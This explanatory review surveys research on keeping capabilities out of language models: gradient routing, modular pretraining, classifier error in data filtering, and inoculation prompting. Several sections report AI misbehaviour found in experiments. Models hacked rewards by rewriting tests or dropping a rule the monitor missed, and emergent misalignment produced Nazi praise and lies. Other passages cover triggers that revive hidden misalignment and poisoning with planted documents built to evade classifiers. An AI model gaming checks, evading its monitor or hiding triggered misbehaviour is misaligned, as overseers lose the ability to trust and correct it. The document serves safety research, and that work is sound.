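Shilov and colleagues developed the method further in December 2025 as Selective Gradient Masking. Their main change was to compute the whole gradient normally and then zero the entries for the weights that flagged text is not allowed to change. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient inside the network, which also changed the gradient reaching earlier layers and disturbed their training. Their approach also still let flagged text update the weights that carry each layer's output onward.

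A transformer layer contains attention heads and a block of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. One experiment reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in every layer of a 64-million-parameter model. These reserved parts held about 1.2 million weights, just under 2% of the model. The training text was then sorted into three classes.

| Class of text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn from it | Story experiment | Wikipedia experiment |
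|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | On | Reserved only | Spanish stories | Biology articles, 3.7% of tokens |
| Clearly harmless | Off | All the others | A random 25% of English stories | A random 10% of other articles |
| Everything else | On | All | The remaining 75% | The remaining 90% |

In the story experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model trained on 466 million tokens of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by another language model. Spanish is a convenient target because it is clear which stories are in Spanish, so the researchers could control exactly how many went unflagged. They also let flagged text update the word embeddings, since Spanish has many tokens that never occur in English.

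Deleting weights can leave a model giving extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the forget loss even if the model has lost little knowledge. To correct such errors, the researchers trained one adjustable number per vocabulary item after deletion, and did the same for the filtered models. With 1% of the Spanish unflagged, the routed model then forgot Spanish almost as thoroughly as a model trained on no Spanish. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

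### Leakage

Leakage measures how much the weights that survive deletion learned from text that escaped the flags. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus a growing amount of Spanish, and recorded the forget loss of each. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss. For a routed model after deletion, they looked up how many tokens of ordinary training would produce the same loss, and divided:

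$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{target tokens that give the same forget loss in ordinary training}}{\text{unflagged target tokens that the routed model trained on}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no flag. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.0067, which means the surviving weights learned about as much from 149 unflagged tokens as an ordinary model learns from one. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from the documents its classifier missed.

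At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish went unflagged. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, even though the same 64 units and one head were a larger share of those models. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that routing will work better in larger models, but the models tested were all very small and spanned only an eightfold range in size, which is limited evidence for extrapolation.

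The figures may also be somewhat too low. To keep the comparison across sizes simple, Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for absurdly low probabilities in this measurement. If deletion pushes some Spanish words below the probability that a model with no knowledge of Spanish would give them, the forget loss makes the model's remaining knowledge look smaller than it is. But any Spanish that leaked from the flagged stories counts in the numerator and not the denominator, which makes leakage look higher than it is.

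Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption by measuring how strongly Spanish and English test stories would change each group of weights in a trained model, relative to the size of those weights. The Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved weights, even with no mask to steer the updates there, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights. The researchers conclude that update size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and that the direction of the updates probably matters too.

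### Biology in a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. The labeling errors occurred naturally, since an article labeled as medicine can contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared routing with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

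They expressed each final loss as a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an unfiltered model could have skipped and still reached that loss. The penalty should be high on biology and low on everything else. The last column gives the result of the relearning test, in fine-tuning steps.

| Treatment | Penalty on general topics | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on biology | Steps to relearn biology |
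|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95–96% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 95–96% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 5% or 6% | 38% | 99% | 350 |
| RMU, applied after training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 50 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps on the remaining text, and so trained on more history and geography than the unfiltered model did. The routed model trained partly on biology, and that knowledge was later deleted. The paper gives the routed model's penalty on general topics as 5% in one place and 6% in another. But the routed model ended up with less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, and it kept more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one. It still lost much of its knowledge of those two subjects, and a developer who wants an able medical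 assistant with no biology might find a 38% penalty hard to accept.

The relearning result is better evidence of whether the knowledge is gone. The routed model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, about two thirds of all the biology text in the original corpus, while the model treated with RMU needed 13 million. RMU only disrupts the use of biology that a model has already learned, so the gap is strong evidence that routing had kept most biology out of the surviving weights.

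The small lead over the weak filter means little, however, because the routed model was also worse on general topics and might have been slower to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched the routed model's. The routed model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, then matched it. They infer that part of the biology had been erased only superficially. Deletion seems to have left the model with about as little knowledge of biology as one trained without the biology articles, which is still a far stronger effect than a tag could achieve.

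They repeated the comparison with military history as the target and got similar trade-offs. They also checked whether a few extreme failures caused the higher biology loss, and found that it was spread over many tokens.

### One training run, several models

Before deletion, the model contains both the flagged knowledge and the rest. A developer could therefore keep the complete version for vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, and release the version without the flagged knowledge to the public. In Shilov and colleagues' default setup, however, the complete version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Training on biology articles updated under 2% of the weights, which limited how much the model could learn from them.

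They then reserved 256 hidden units instead of 64 and let flagged text also update the embeddings and the weights that carry each layer's output onward. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before deletion and was 88% after it, compared with 95% for a filtered model, so more biology had leaked into the weights that stayed. A developer who wants to use the model both before and after deletion has to give up some quality in one of the two versions.

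Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built their method around this use in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a separate small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, next to a shared core that is always active. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2, \ldots, E_N$ are the modules, a layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

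where $m_i$ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns, and the core learns only some of the time, in the main experiment on half of the batches. That fraction is an adjustable setting. Letting the core learn more often makes the complete model better at virology and the deletion less thorough. On some batches of ordinary text, the training program also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.

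The models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for private code. Each version of the routed model was compared with a separate model trained on the matching filtered corpus. The routed model performed almost the same as the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose, and its single training run took a fifth of the computation used for the filtered models. Virology performance also held up with all four modules on, although the model had never trained in that configuration. Since each module can be on or off, the four modules give sixteen possible versions of the model.

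Another low-compute method also worked. The researchers trained a model on filtered text and then fine-tuned a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. With complete labels, this matched filtering about as well as routing did, but it did worse when several adapters were active together. When half of the training text had no label, the adapters did no better than filtering, while routing removed considerably more of the flagged knowledge, which is consistent with absorption. Roland and colleagues say nobody has directly tested whether absorption is the reason.

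*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), from about the same time, divides knowledge much more finely. It gives every source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own fixed selection of units from a removable pool. To make the model forget a source, the developers stop applying its selection.

Until the modules are deleted, a routed model has as much knowledge as a tagged one that can use its "bad" token, and switching them off on a company's servers gives no protection if the complete weights leak. The protection comes from releasing only weights with the modules deleted. Roland and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, and the routed model resisted about as well as a filtered one. They describe that amount as the budget of a limited adversary. It is far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

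### Small models and stand-in subjects

The two models of Shilov and colleagues are tiny by current standards, and biology made up nearly 4% of their Wikipedia corpus, probably a much larger share than dangerous text has on the web. Both models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP to be informative, so the researchers relied on prediction loss. The relearning experiments on medical text had already cast doubt on loss as a measure of knowledge. The modular models go up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues trained only one of each model at 2 billion parameters and above, and they too measured loss.

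In the modular experiments, larger models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models, probably because they inferred more from the rest of their training data. A sufficiently large model might still have enough knowledge of virology to be dangerous after its virology module is deleted, and so might one trained on filtered data.

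No one has shown how fine-tuning a routed model into a chat assistant affects the separation, which it could strengthen or weaken. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, while Shilov and colleagues used a simpler design. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to that architecture, with removable experts for hazardous knowledge. Cloud co-authored all three main studies described so far, so replication by a separate group would be valuable.

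### Routing in reinforcement learning

Routing can also confine behavior that a model learns through reinforcement learning. Models often learn reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways their developers didn't intend. The usual remedy is a monitor that flags hacking and lowers the reward, but if the monitor misses some kinds of hack, the model learns to use those.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor only to decide which weights learn. They freeze a finished model and add two small sets of new units, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. If the monitor flags an attempt, it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, it updates both. The model also trains with the retain adapter alone on a separate task where hacking is impossible, so that it can work without the forget adapter.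 After training, they delete the forget adapter.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using puzzles in which it had to combine given integers to reach a target number. The model returned both its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor caught, or by deleting the rule that each integer must be used once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using the first trick but used the second on about 26% of puzzles. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model honest. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles before deletion and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before this training. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and deleted one, the model still cheated on about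 22% of puzzles, so the improvement depended on the routing.

Absorption may not explain this result. The model found the trick that the monitor could catch, kept using it, and never developed the others, so there was little undetected cheating for the forget adapter to absorb. Ward and colleagues also point out that undetected cheating could have less effect simply because the forget adapter already makes such cheating likely, as in the toy calculation above. They use "absorption" only for a different effect, in which a larger share of each update goes to the forget adapter. In exploratory tests they did not find the clear separation of update sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak.

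The method failed in one small environment, where the model came to cheat on every attempt and so never produced an honest answer that the reward could reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter, because unflagged attempts update both adapters. When the developers delete the forget adapter, they then remove those skills along with the cheating.

Ward and colleagues' largest experiment used ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and flagged only a fifth of the cheating records. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did not cheat on any of 99 tasks. The original model cheated on about 30% of them, as did a model fine-tuned only on honest records. The researchers ran each method once, and they note that a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

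That last result must come from the retain adapter, whose training apparently taught the model to solve tasks honestly even when told otherwise. Deleted knowledge can't explain it, because the original weights were frozen throughout and still contain whatever knowledge of cheating Qwen3-32B had. Deleting the forget adapter removed only what this training had added. Routing during pretraining can keep a subject out of the weights that remain. When routing is added to a finished model, it can stop further training from spreading a bad habit, but it doesn't remove the model's earlier knowledge.

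## What happens when the classifier is wrong

The running example has so far assumed a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 20,000 target documents in a corpus of 1,000,000. Recall and precision measure how far a real classifier falls short. Recall is the share of target documents that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target domain. Shilov and colleagues report a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*.

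Those figures may describe the keyword list rather than the small classifier that reviewed its catches. Shilov and colleagues link them to the removal of over 8% of the training data, which is how much the keyword list alone removed in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline. In the later, smaller batch, the classifier released about 47% of the documents the keywords had caught, roughly what we would expect if a little over half of them were harmless. Whichever stage they describe, the figures are consistent with a filter designed to miss very little, and O'Brien and colleagues write that they erred towards removing too much to keep false negatives low.

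With 98% recall, the classifier flags 19,600 of the 20,000 target documents and misses 400. If those 19,600 make up 44% of everything it flags, it flags about 44,500 documents, of which about 24,900 are harmless. Most of the flagged documents are therefore harmless, even though the classifier flags only 2.5% of harmless documents, because harmless documents outnumber target documents 49 to 1.

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If only 2,000 documents belonged to the target domain, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 1,960 of them and about 25,400 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 7%. A developer therefore can't expect precision measured on a balanced test set to hold on web text, where dangerous material is scarce.

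### The same errors under each treatment

| Treatment | 400 missed target documents | 24,900 harmless documents flagged by mistake | 19,600 target documents flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Train the model normally | Lost | Never reach the model |
| Tagging | Train the model, labelled "good" | Train the model, labelled "bad" | Train the model, labelled "bad" |
| Gradient routing | Teach the surviving weights about as much as 2 to 8 documents would | Train the reserved weights, then disappear with them | Train the reserved weights, then disappear with them |
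| Reversing the gradient | Train the model normally | Make the model worse at harmless text | Make the model worse at target text |

Masking the loss on whole documents gives the same results as filtering.

The filtered model trains on about 955,500 documents, 400 of them from the target domain, so 2% of the target text remains. Filtering also removes harmless pages that resemble the target. One such page, from the training data for Rathi and Radford's classifier, is an article about growing food without soil that mentions pathogens, E. coli and salmonella. O'Brien and colleagues' filter could easily have deleted an article like this one, because "pathogen" was on their keyword list and two listed terms were enough to delete a document.

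O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for such losses in their "weak filter" version. In the last stage of training, they replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Their models kept their abilities outside biology, but false positives would do most of their damage inside biology, so this result is little evidence of how much the mistakes hurt the models.

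Tagging keeps every document, so the model still learns what a false positive says, but under the wrong label. Because 56% of the text tagged "bad" is harmless, a tester who samples from the model after "bad" will see less target text than the model can produce. A prompt corrects for this. If the prompt is ten times more likely in target text than in other text, the share of target text after "bad" rises from 44% to 89%.

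For routing, the range of 2 to 8 documents comes from multiplying 400 by the leakage of 0.005 to 0.02 that Shilov and colleagues measured when removing Spanish from a small model. This range is probably too optimistic for a real corpus, because every missed Spanish story in those runs went into the class of uncertain text. If developers fill the clearly harmless class, which trains with the reserved weights switched off, with a random 10% of the unflagged documents, about 40 of the 400 missed documents will land there. The surviving weights would learn from them more or less normally, and the total effect would be closer to 45 documents than to 5. Developers could reduce this by filling that class with the documents that the classifier scores as least suspicious.

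### How missed documents reach the "good" distribution

The 400 missed documents make up 0.042% of the documents under "good", so after that tag the mixture formula starts from a small prior instead of zero. If a prompt is 1,000 times likelier in target text than elsewhere, the probability of a continuation from the target domain is

$$\frac{0.00042 \times 1000}{0.00042 \times 1000 + 0.99958} \approx 30\%$$

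Without any tag, the probability for the same prompt is 95%. If each sentence of a prompt favours the target domain ten to one, the probability with the "good" tag is 0.4% after one sentence, 4% after two, 30% after three and 81% after four.

The general relation shows what each error contributes. Let α be the share of target text in the corpus and *f* the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags by mistake. The odds of the target domain after "good" are

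$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1 - \text{recall}}{1 - f}$$

In the running example, the second factor is 0.02/0.975, or about 1/49. The tag therefore makes an attacker write about 1.7 more sentences, if each sentence shifts the odds by a factor of ten. Raising recall from 98% to 99.8% would cut the missed documents from 400 to 40 and make the attacker write one more sentence. False positives have little effect here, since flagging ten times as many harmless documents would raise the odds by only about 30%.

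This calculation treats the missed documents as typical of the target domain, and they probably aren't. A classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous explanation in everyday words. The "good" distribution would then contain the target domain mostly in these unusual forms, so a prompt full of technical terms would have less effect than the formula predicts, and a plainly worded one would have more.

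### Choosing a threshold

A developer can move the classifier's threshold to miss less unwanted text, but it will then flag more acceptable text, and vice versa. Korbak and colleagues trained models at several thresholds for both conditional training and filtering, and kept the ones that best balanced avoiding unwanted text with general ability.

| Task | Threshold for tagging a sentence "bad" | Threshold for deleting a document |
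|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Probability above about 0.00056 | Average above about 0.00078 |
| Personal data | Any detection | More than one detection per 3,500 characters |
| Python style | Any violation | More than one violation per 420 characters |

The chosen settings were stricter for tagging than for filtering on every task. This fits the error table, since the model still learns from a harmless sentence tagged "bad" but not from a deleted document. The comparison isn't exact, because the tagging thresholds apply to single sentences or lines and the filtering thresholds to averages over a document. A filter with no tolerance would have deleted every document that contained even one place name.

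Korbak and colleagues' measures could detect when the scorer marked too much ordinary text "bad", but not when it marked bad text "good". They put "good" in front of GPT-3's texts when they estimated the model's divergence from GPT-3. If the scorer had marked too much ordinary text "bad", those texts would have been improbable after "good", and the estimated divergence would have risen. But the same scorer labelled the training text and graded the samples. If it missed a sneer in the corpus and the model later wrote a similar one, it would probably have missed that too. An ablation of this kind can therefore show when a threshold is too strict for general ability, but whatever the threshold, it can't count the bad text that the scorer misses.

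Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by using text whose true label they knew. On the bilingual stories, they set recall and the false positive rate by hand and compared routing with filtering across the range. Filtering matched routing at removing Spanish only when recall was perfect, and routing's advantage was largest when recall was between 40% and 80%. But routed models were worse at English over most of the range, and the gap was widest when the classifier made few errors of either kind. A classifier with 98% recall that wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless text is close to that case, so routing helps less there than its low leakage suggests. In every run, 10% of the English stories kept a correct "clearly harmless" label, so the experiment didn't test mistakes in that class.

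### Noisy labels

Rathi and Radford measured how much label errors weaken filtering. They took the token labels from their best medical classifier, flipped a random share of them, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of labels flipped, the error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

A label is correct if the classifier was right and the label wasn't flipped, or if the classifier was wrong and the label was flipped. The classifier's accuracy was 0.89, so 11% of the labels were wrong before any flips. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate to about 19%.

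The compute slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when errors were rare, but made little difference when they were already common. The same small reduction in the error rate therefore helps more when the classifier is already good.

Random flips differ from a real classifier's mistakes, though. They let through a small share of every medical topic, whereas a real classifier might catch nearly all of cardiology and miss most folk remedies. They also flip both classes at the same rate, so they turn a lot of harmless text into flagged text. And the 11% is disagreement with labels from a sparse autoencoder, which Rathi and Radford describe as noisy, so some of it may not be error.

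A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging far more text. Rathi and Radford loosened the threshold for loss masking in steps and again trained models of several sizes. At large enough scale, models trained with more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of knowing little medicine while keeping their other knowledge. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that an aggressive classifier removes nearly all the target text but leaves some of the harmless text, from which a large model can still learn other subjects.

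Suppose a looser threshold on the running corpus misses only 20 target documents but flags 300,000 harmless ones. The model then reads one target document for every 34,000 harmless ones, instead of every 2,400. It also loses almost a third of its harmless text, and Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filters lowered performance across the board. The method suits a developer who has more text than they can use, but is much less attractive to one who already repeats the corpus to get enough tokens.

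### Target text inside harmless documents

All these counts treat a document as either inside or outside the target domain, so they leave out documents that are partly inside it. GPT-2, for example, picked up French from English pages. In Rathi and Radford's example of such a page, a writer concedes in English that others are smarter, then adds in French that he is no fool.

If a classifier labelled that page as English, the page would count as a true negative, but the model would still train on the French. A document filter can therefore have perfect recall and still let target text through. In the running corpus, suppose that 1% of the harmless documents that pass the filter contain a passage from the target domain, and that each passage is a twentieth of a document long. Those passages add up to nearly 480 documents' worth of target text, more than the 400 documents that the classifier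 missed.

The problem is much larger in medicine. So many of Rathi and Radford's documents contained medical tokens that at least 59% of the corpus must have passed their document filter with some medical text in it.

This makes it misleading to compare the scores of classifiers that label different units, such as documents and tokens. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On ordinary educational web pages, Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and their token classifier had 0.89. The token classifier was still the better filter, because finding the medical words in a page is harder but more useful than deciding whether the page is mostly about medicine. Recall of 98% and precision of 44% give an F1 of 0.61, though those figures come from a different subject and a different mix of text.

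Token labels are harder to obtain, but Rathi and Radford found that a classifier can learn them from coarser labels. They had a large language model label whole documents or sentences, gave each token the label of its document or sentence, and trained token classifiers on the result. The resulting filters were slightly worse than the original, and the gap grew with model size, but they still worked.

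They also tested whether a strong classifier can become more accurate than the weak classifier it learns from. The weak classifier, built on language models of 13 million parameters, labelled fresh text, and a classifier built on models of 224 million parameters was trained on those labels. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but the larger document classifier was consistently less accurate. This matters most for subjects on which developers have no reliable labels.

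Even a perfect token classifier would miss some text that contributes to a capability. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to find medical knowledge, and they point out that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge.

### Whether a few hundred documents are enough to matter

The 400 missed documents are 2% of the target text, and how much a model learns from them may depend on its size. Shilov and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that the number of malicious documents attackers must plant in a training corpus to influence a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow.

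Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need more accurate classifiers. A larger model usually trains on a larger corpus, and at a fixed recall the number of missed documents grows with the corpus. If 2% of documents are target text, a classifier with 98% recall misses 400 in a corpus of 1 million and 40,000 in a corpus of 100 million. To miss only 400 in the larger corpus, it would need 99.98% recall.

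The poisoning result supports this conclusion better for behaviour than for knowledge. An attacker's documents all teach the same narrow association, such as a trigger phrase and a response to it. The documents a biology filter misses teach many different facts, a few each, and 400 of them can't cover a subject. Rathi and Radford's results also count against the conclusion, since filtering slowed their larger models more than their smaller ones, even with an imperfect classifier. They acknowledge that this trend could reverse, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to settle the question.

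A classifier that reviews documents caught by keywords can release harmless ones, but it will also release some target documents, so it can only lower recall. There is some direct evidence of the effect at 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' models with and without the reviewing classifier scored within about 2.5 points of each other on both versions of the weapons-related biology test, so the extra misses, however many there were, didn't add measurable knowledge. But the unfiltered model had fairly little knowledge of biology, which limited the test's room to show a difference.

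A recall of 98% on ordinary text doesn't apply to text chosen to evade the classifier. An attacker who can test documents against a similar classifier will plant only the ones that pass. Tagging then labels those documents "good", and the model learns from them how to write in normal use.

### Which error matters for which goal

For a developer who only wants civil output, false negatives matter most, because they put unwanted text under "good". Tagging lets that developer flag text liberally, since a false positive is mislabeled but stays in the training data. But if most frank discussion of racism or illness is tagged "bad", a model always conditioned on "good" will write about those subjects less naturally than it could, even though it was trained on plenty of text about them.

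A developer who filters data to keep a model from learning a subject also cares most about false negatives, but reducing them means removing more harmless text, starting with the text closest to that subject. This happened when Shilov and colleagues widened their Wikipedia filter beyond biology. A wider filter makes sense if the model has no use for the neighbouring subjects. If it does, flagging single tokens or routing the gradient is probably a better use of effort than lowering the threshold.

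If a developer uses tags and wants the model to stay ignorant of the target material, the classifier's accuracy makes no difference. A perfect classifier would tag all 20,000 target documents "bad" and the 98% classifier tags 400 of them "good", but the model trains on all 20,000 in both cases.

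## Inoculation prompting as the fine-tuning counterpart of tagging

A document classifier can't separate an unwanted trait from a wanted skill when both are in the same example. Developers often face this problem in fine-tuning. For example, a set of programming answers might teach a model to write working Python but also to leave security holes in it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on such insecure code also changed models in ways unrelated to programming. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. After this fine-tuning, about 20% of the answers OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to their test questions were misaligned.

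Inoculation prompting keeps the training answers and changes only the prompt in front of them. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied it to insecure code as follows:

1. Take the insecure-code dataset, which pairs ordinary programming requests with answers that contain security holes.
2. Before every example, put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." (A system prompt is an instruction that the developer sets at the start of a conversation.)
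3. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. Use the model without that prompt.

The prompt plays the same role as the "bad" token in conditional training. After inoculation prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The same prompt also worked on a dataset of cheating on tasks and on one in which an assistant merely states odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

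The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, even without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prompt asked for malice in general and not for security holes. They count the result as a success because they wanted the model to learn the narrow task without the wider change in character, but a developer who objected to the security holes themselves would not.

### Why asking for a trait can keep a model from learning it

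Training changes a model most where it predicts the text badly. Training on a malicious answer changes the model a lot if it gives that answer a probability of 1%, but very little if a prompt has already raised the probability to 90%. Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the prompt already accounts for the trait, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour. The model still has to learn whatever the prompt doesn't account for.

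They tested this by fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-7B on answers to school mathematics questions, with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models displayed only one of the two traits on new questions, under a system prompt to be concise.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
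| A neutral prompt | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The model with the neutral prompt learned both traits together. Each inoculated model mostly learned the trait its prompt left out, though no training example showed that trait alone. The result depends somewhat on the test prompt, because the 75% fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

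Tan and colleagues also found that the prompt has to describe the trait. A meaningless string of characters didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a prompt about writing code with no reference to faults in it. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts containing "malicious" nearly eliminated the misalignment, while "You are evil" did much less.

The best evidence that inoculation relies on what the model already associates with a prompt comes from a two-stage experiment. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers under "You are Alice.", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model had no learned association with the Alice prompt, and the German spread to Bob. In a similar experiment with capital letters,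 however, the Alice prompt worked only weakly.

Another result fits this explanation less well. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a hidden preference through unrelated data. Tan and colleagues reproduced this by telling GPT-4.1 to love owls and having it write lists of numbers. A copy trained on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. An inoculation prompt about loving owls prevented this, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

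### Predicting which prompts will work

If the explanation is right, prompts that bring out the trait more strongly before fine-tuning should inoculate better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, the training data was Python functions that pass the single test shown in the problem by returning a fixed value and fail on everything else. One inoculation prompt told the model that its code should work only on the provided test. They measured how much unwanted behaviour each candidate prompt produced in the original model, and then how well it worked as an inoculation.

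| Model | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B, base version | Abusive replies to forum posts | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |

The correlations support the explanation, and a developer can use them to choose a prompt before training. But three prompts that strongly produced agreement with wrong answers were poor inoculations. The results for the base version of Qwen 2, which has no training in following instructions, are harder to reconcile with the explanation. None of the prompts made it cheat on the programming problems before fine-tuning, yet inoculation still reduced cheating afterward. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much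 worse, so the prompt's meaning mattered even though the model hadn't acted on it beforehand. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show whether it did.

Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they applied the method to clean data, apart from somewhat weaker instruction following in one setting. A developer can therefore put the prompt before every example without knowing which ones show the trait, but has to know what the trait is to describe it. In preliminary experiments, the protection also weakened with longer training. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more willing to show the trait when a user asked for it.

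### Traits that survive behind a context

Tan and colleagues found it relatively easy to bring the misalignment back. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers again under the system prompt "You are evil" and, to some degree, under "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for malice. Even "You write secure code" had some effect, which the researchers call surprising. They conclude that inoculation differs from unlearning, because the model may still pick up the inoculated knowledge or tendencies.

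Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for more of these triggers by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same "malicious, evil" prompt, with eight random seeds, and testing it under harmless system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a truth-seeking or honest assistant, and especially many when the prompt said to tell it like it is and not worry about political correctness. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

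Their most extreme case used 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a preference for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After normal fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when that instruction was present. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." They excluded one model from later tests because inoculation failed. Most of the others almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. The trait also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!", where some models never showed it and others showed it 90% of the time, and under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left much narrower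 triggers, so these results don't establish what usually happens.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which prompts act as triggers. Prompts that brought the suppressed behaviour back more strongly produced activations, just before the model's reply, that were closer to those under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did. It could help explain why an opposite instruction also triggers the behaviour, since a prompt and its negation may produce similar activations. It also means that developers can't reliably judge whether a prompt is safe by reading it.

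Such triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code nearly removed the difference, though misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the Python prompt (0.41%) as without it. The models had learned to treat a coding format as a tag, although nobody had intended it as one.

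### Reward hacking in production training

The main evidence that inoculation works at the scale of a commercial model comes from Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in late 2025 on models that learned reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning and then became more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. When the training prompts presented the hacking as acceptable, the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

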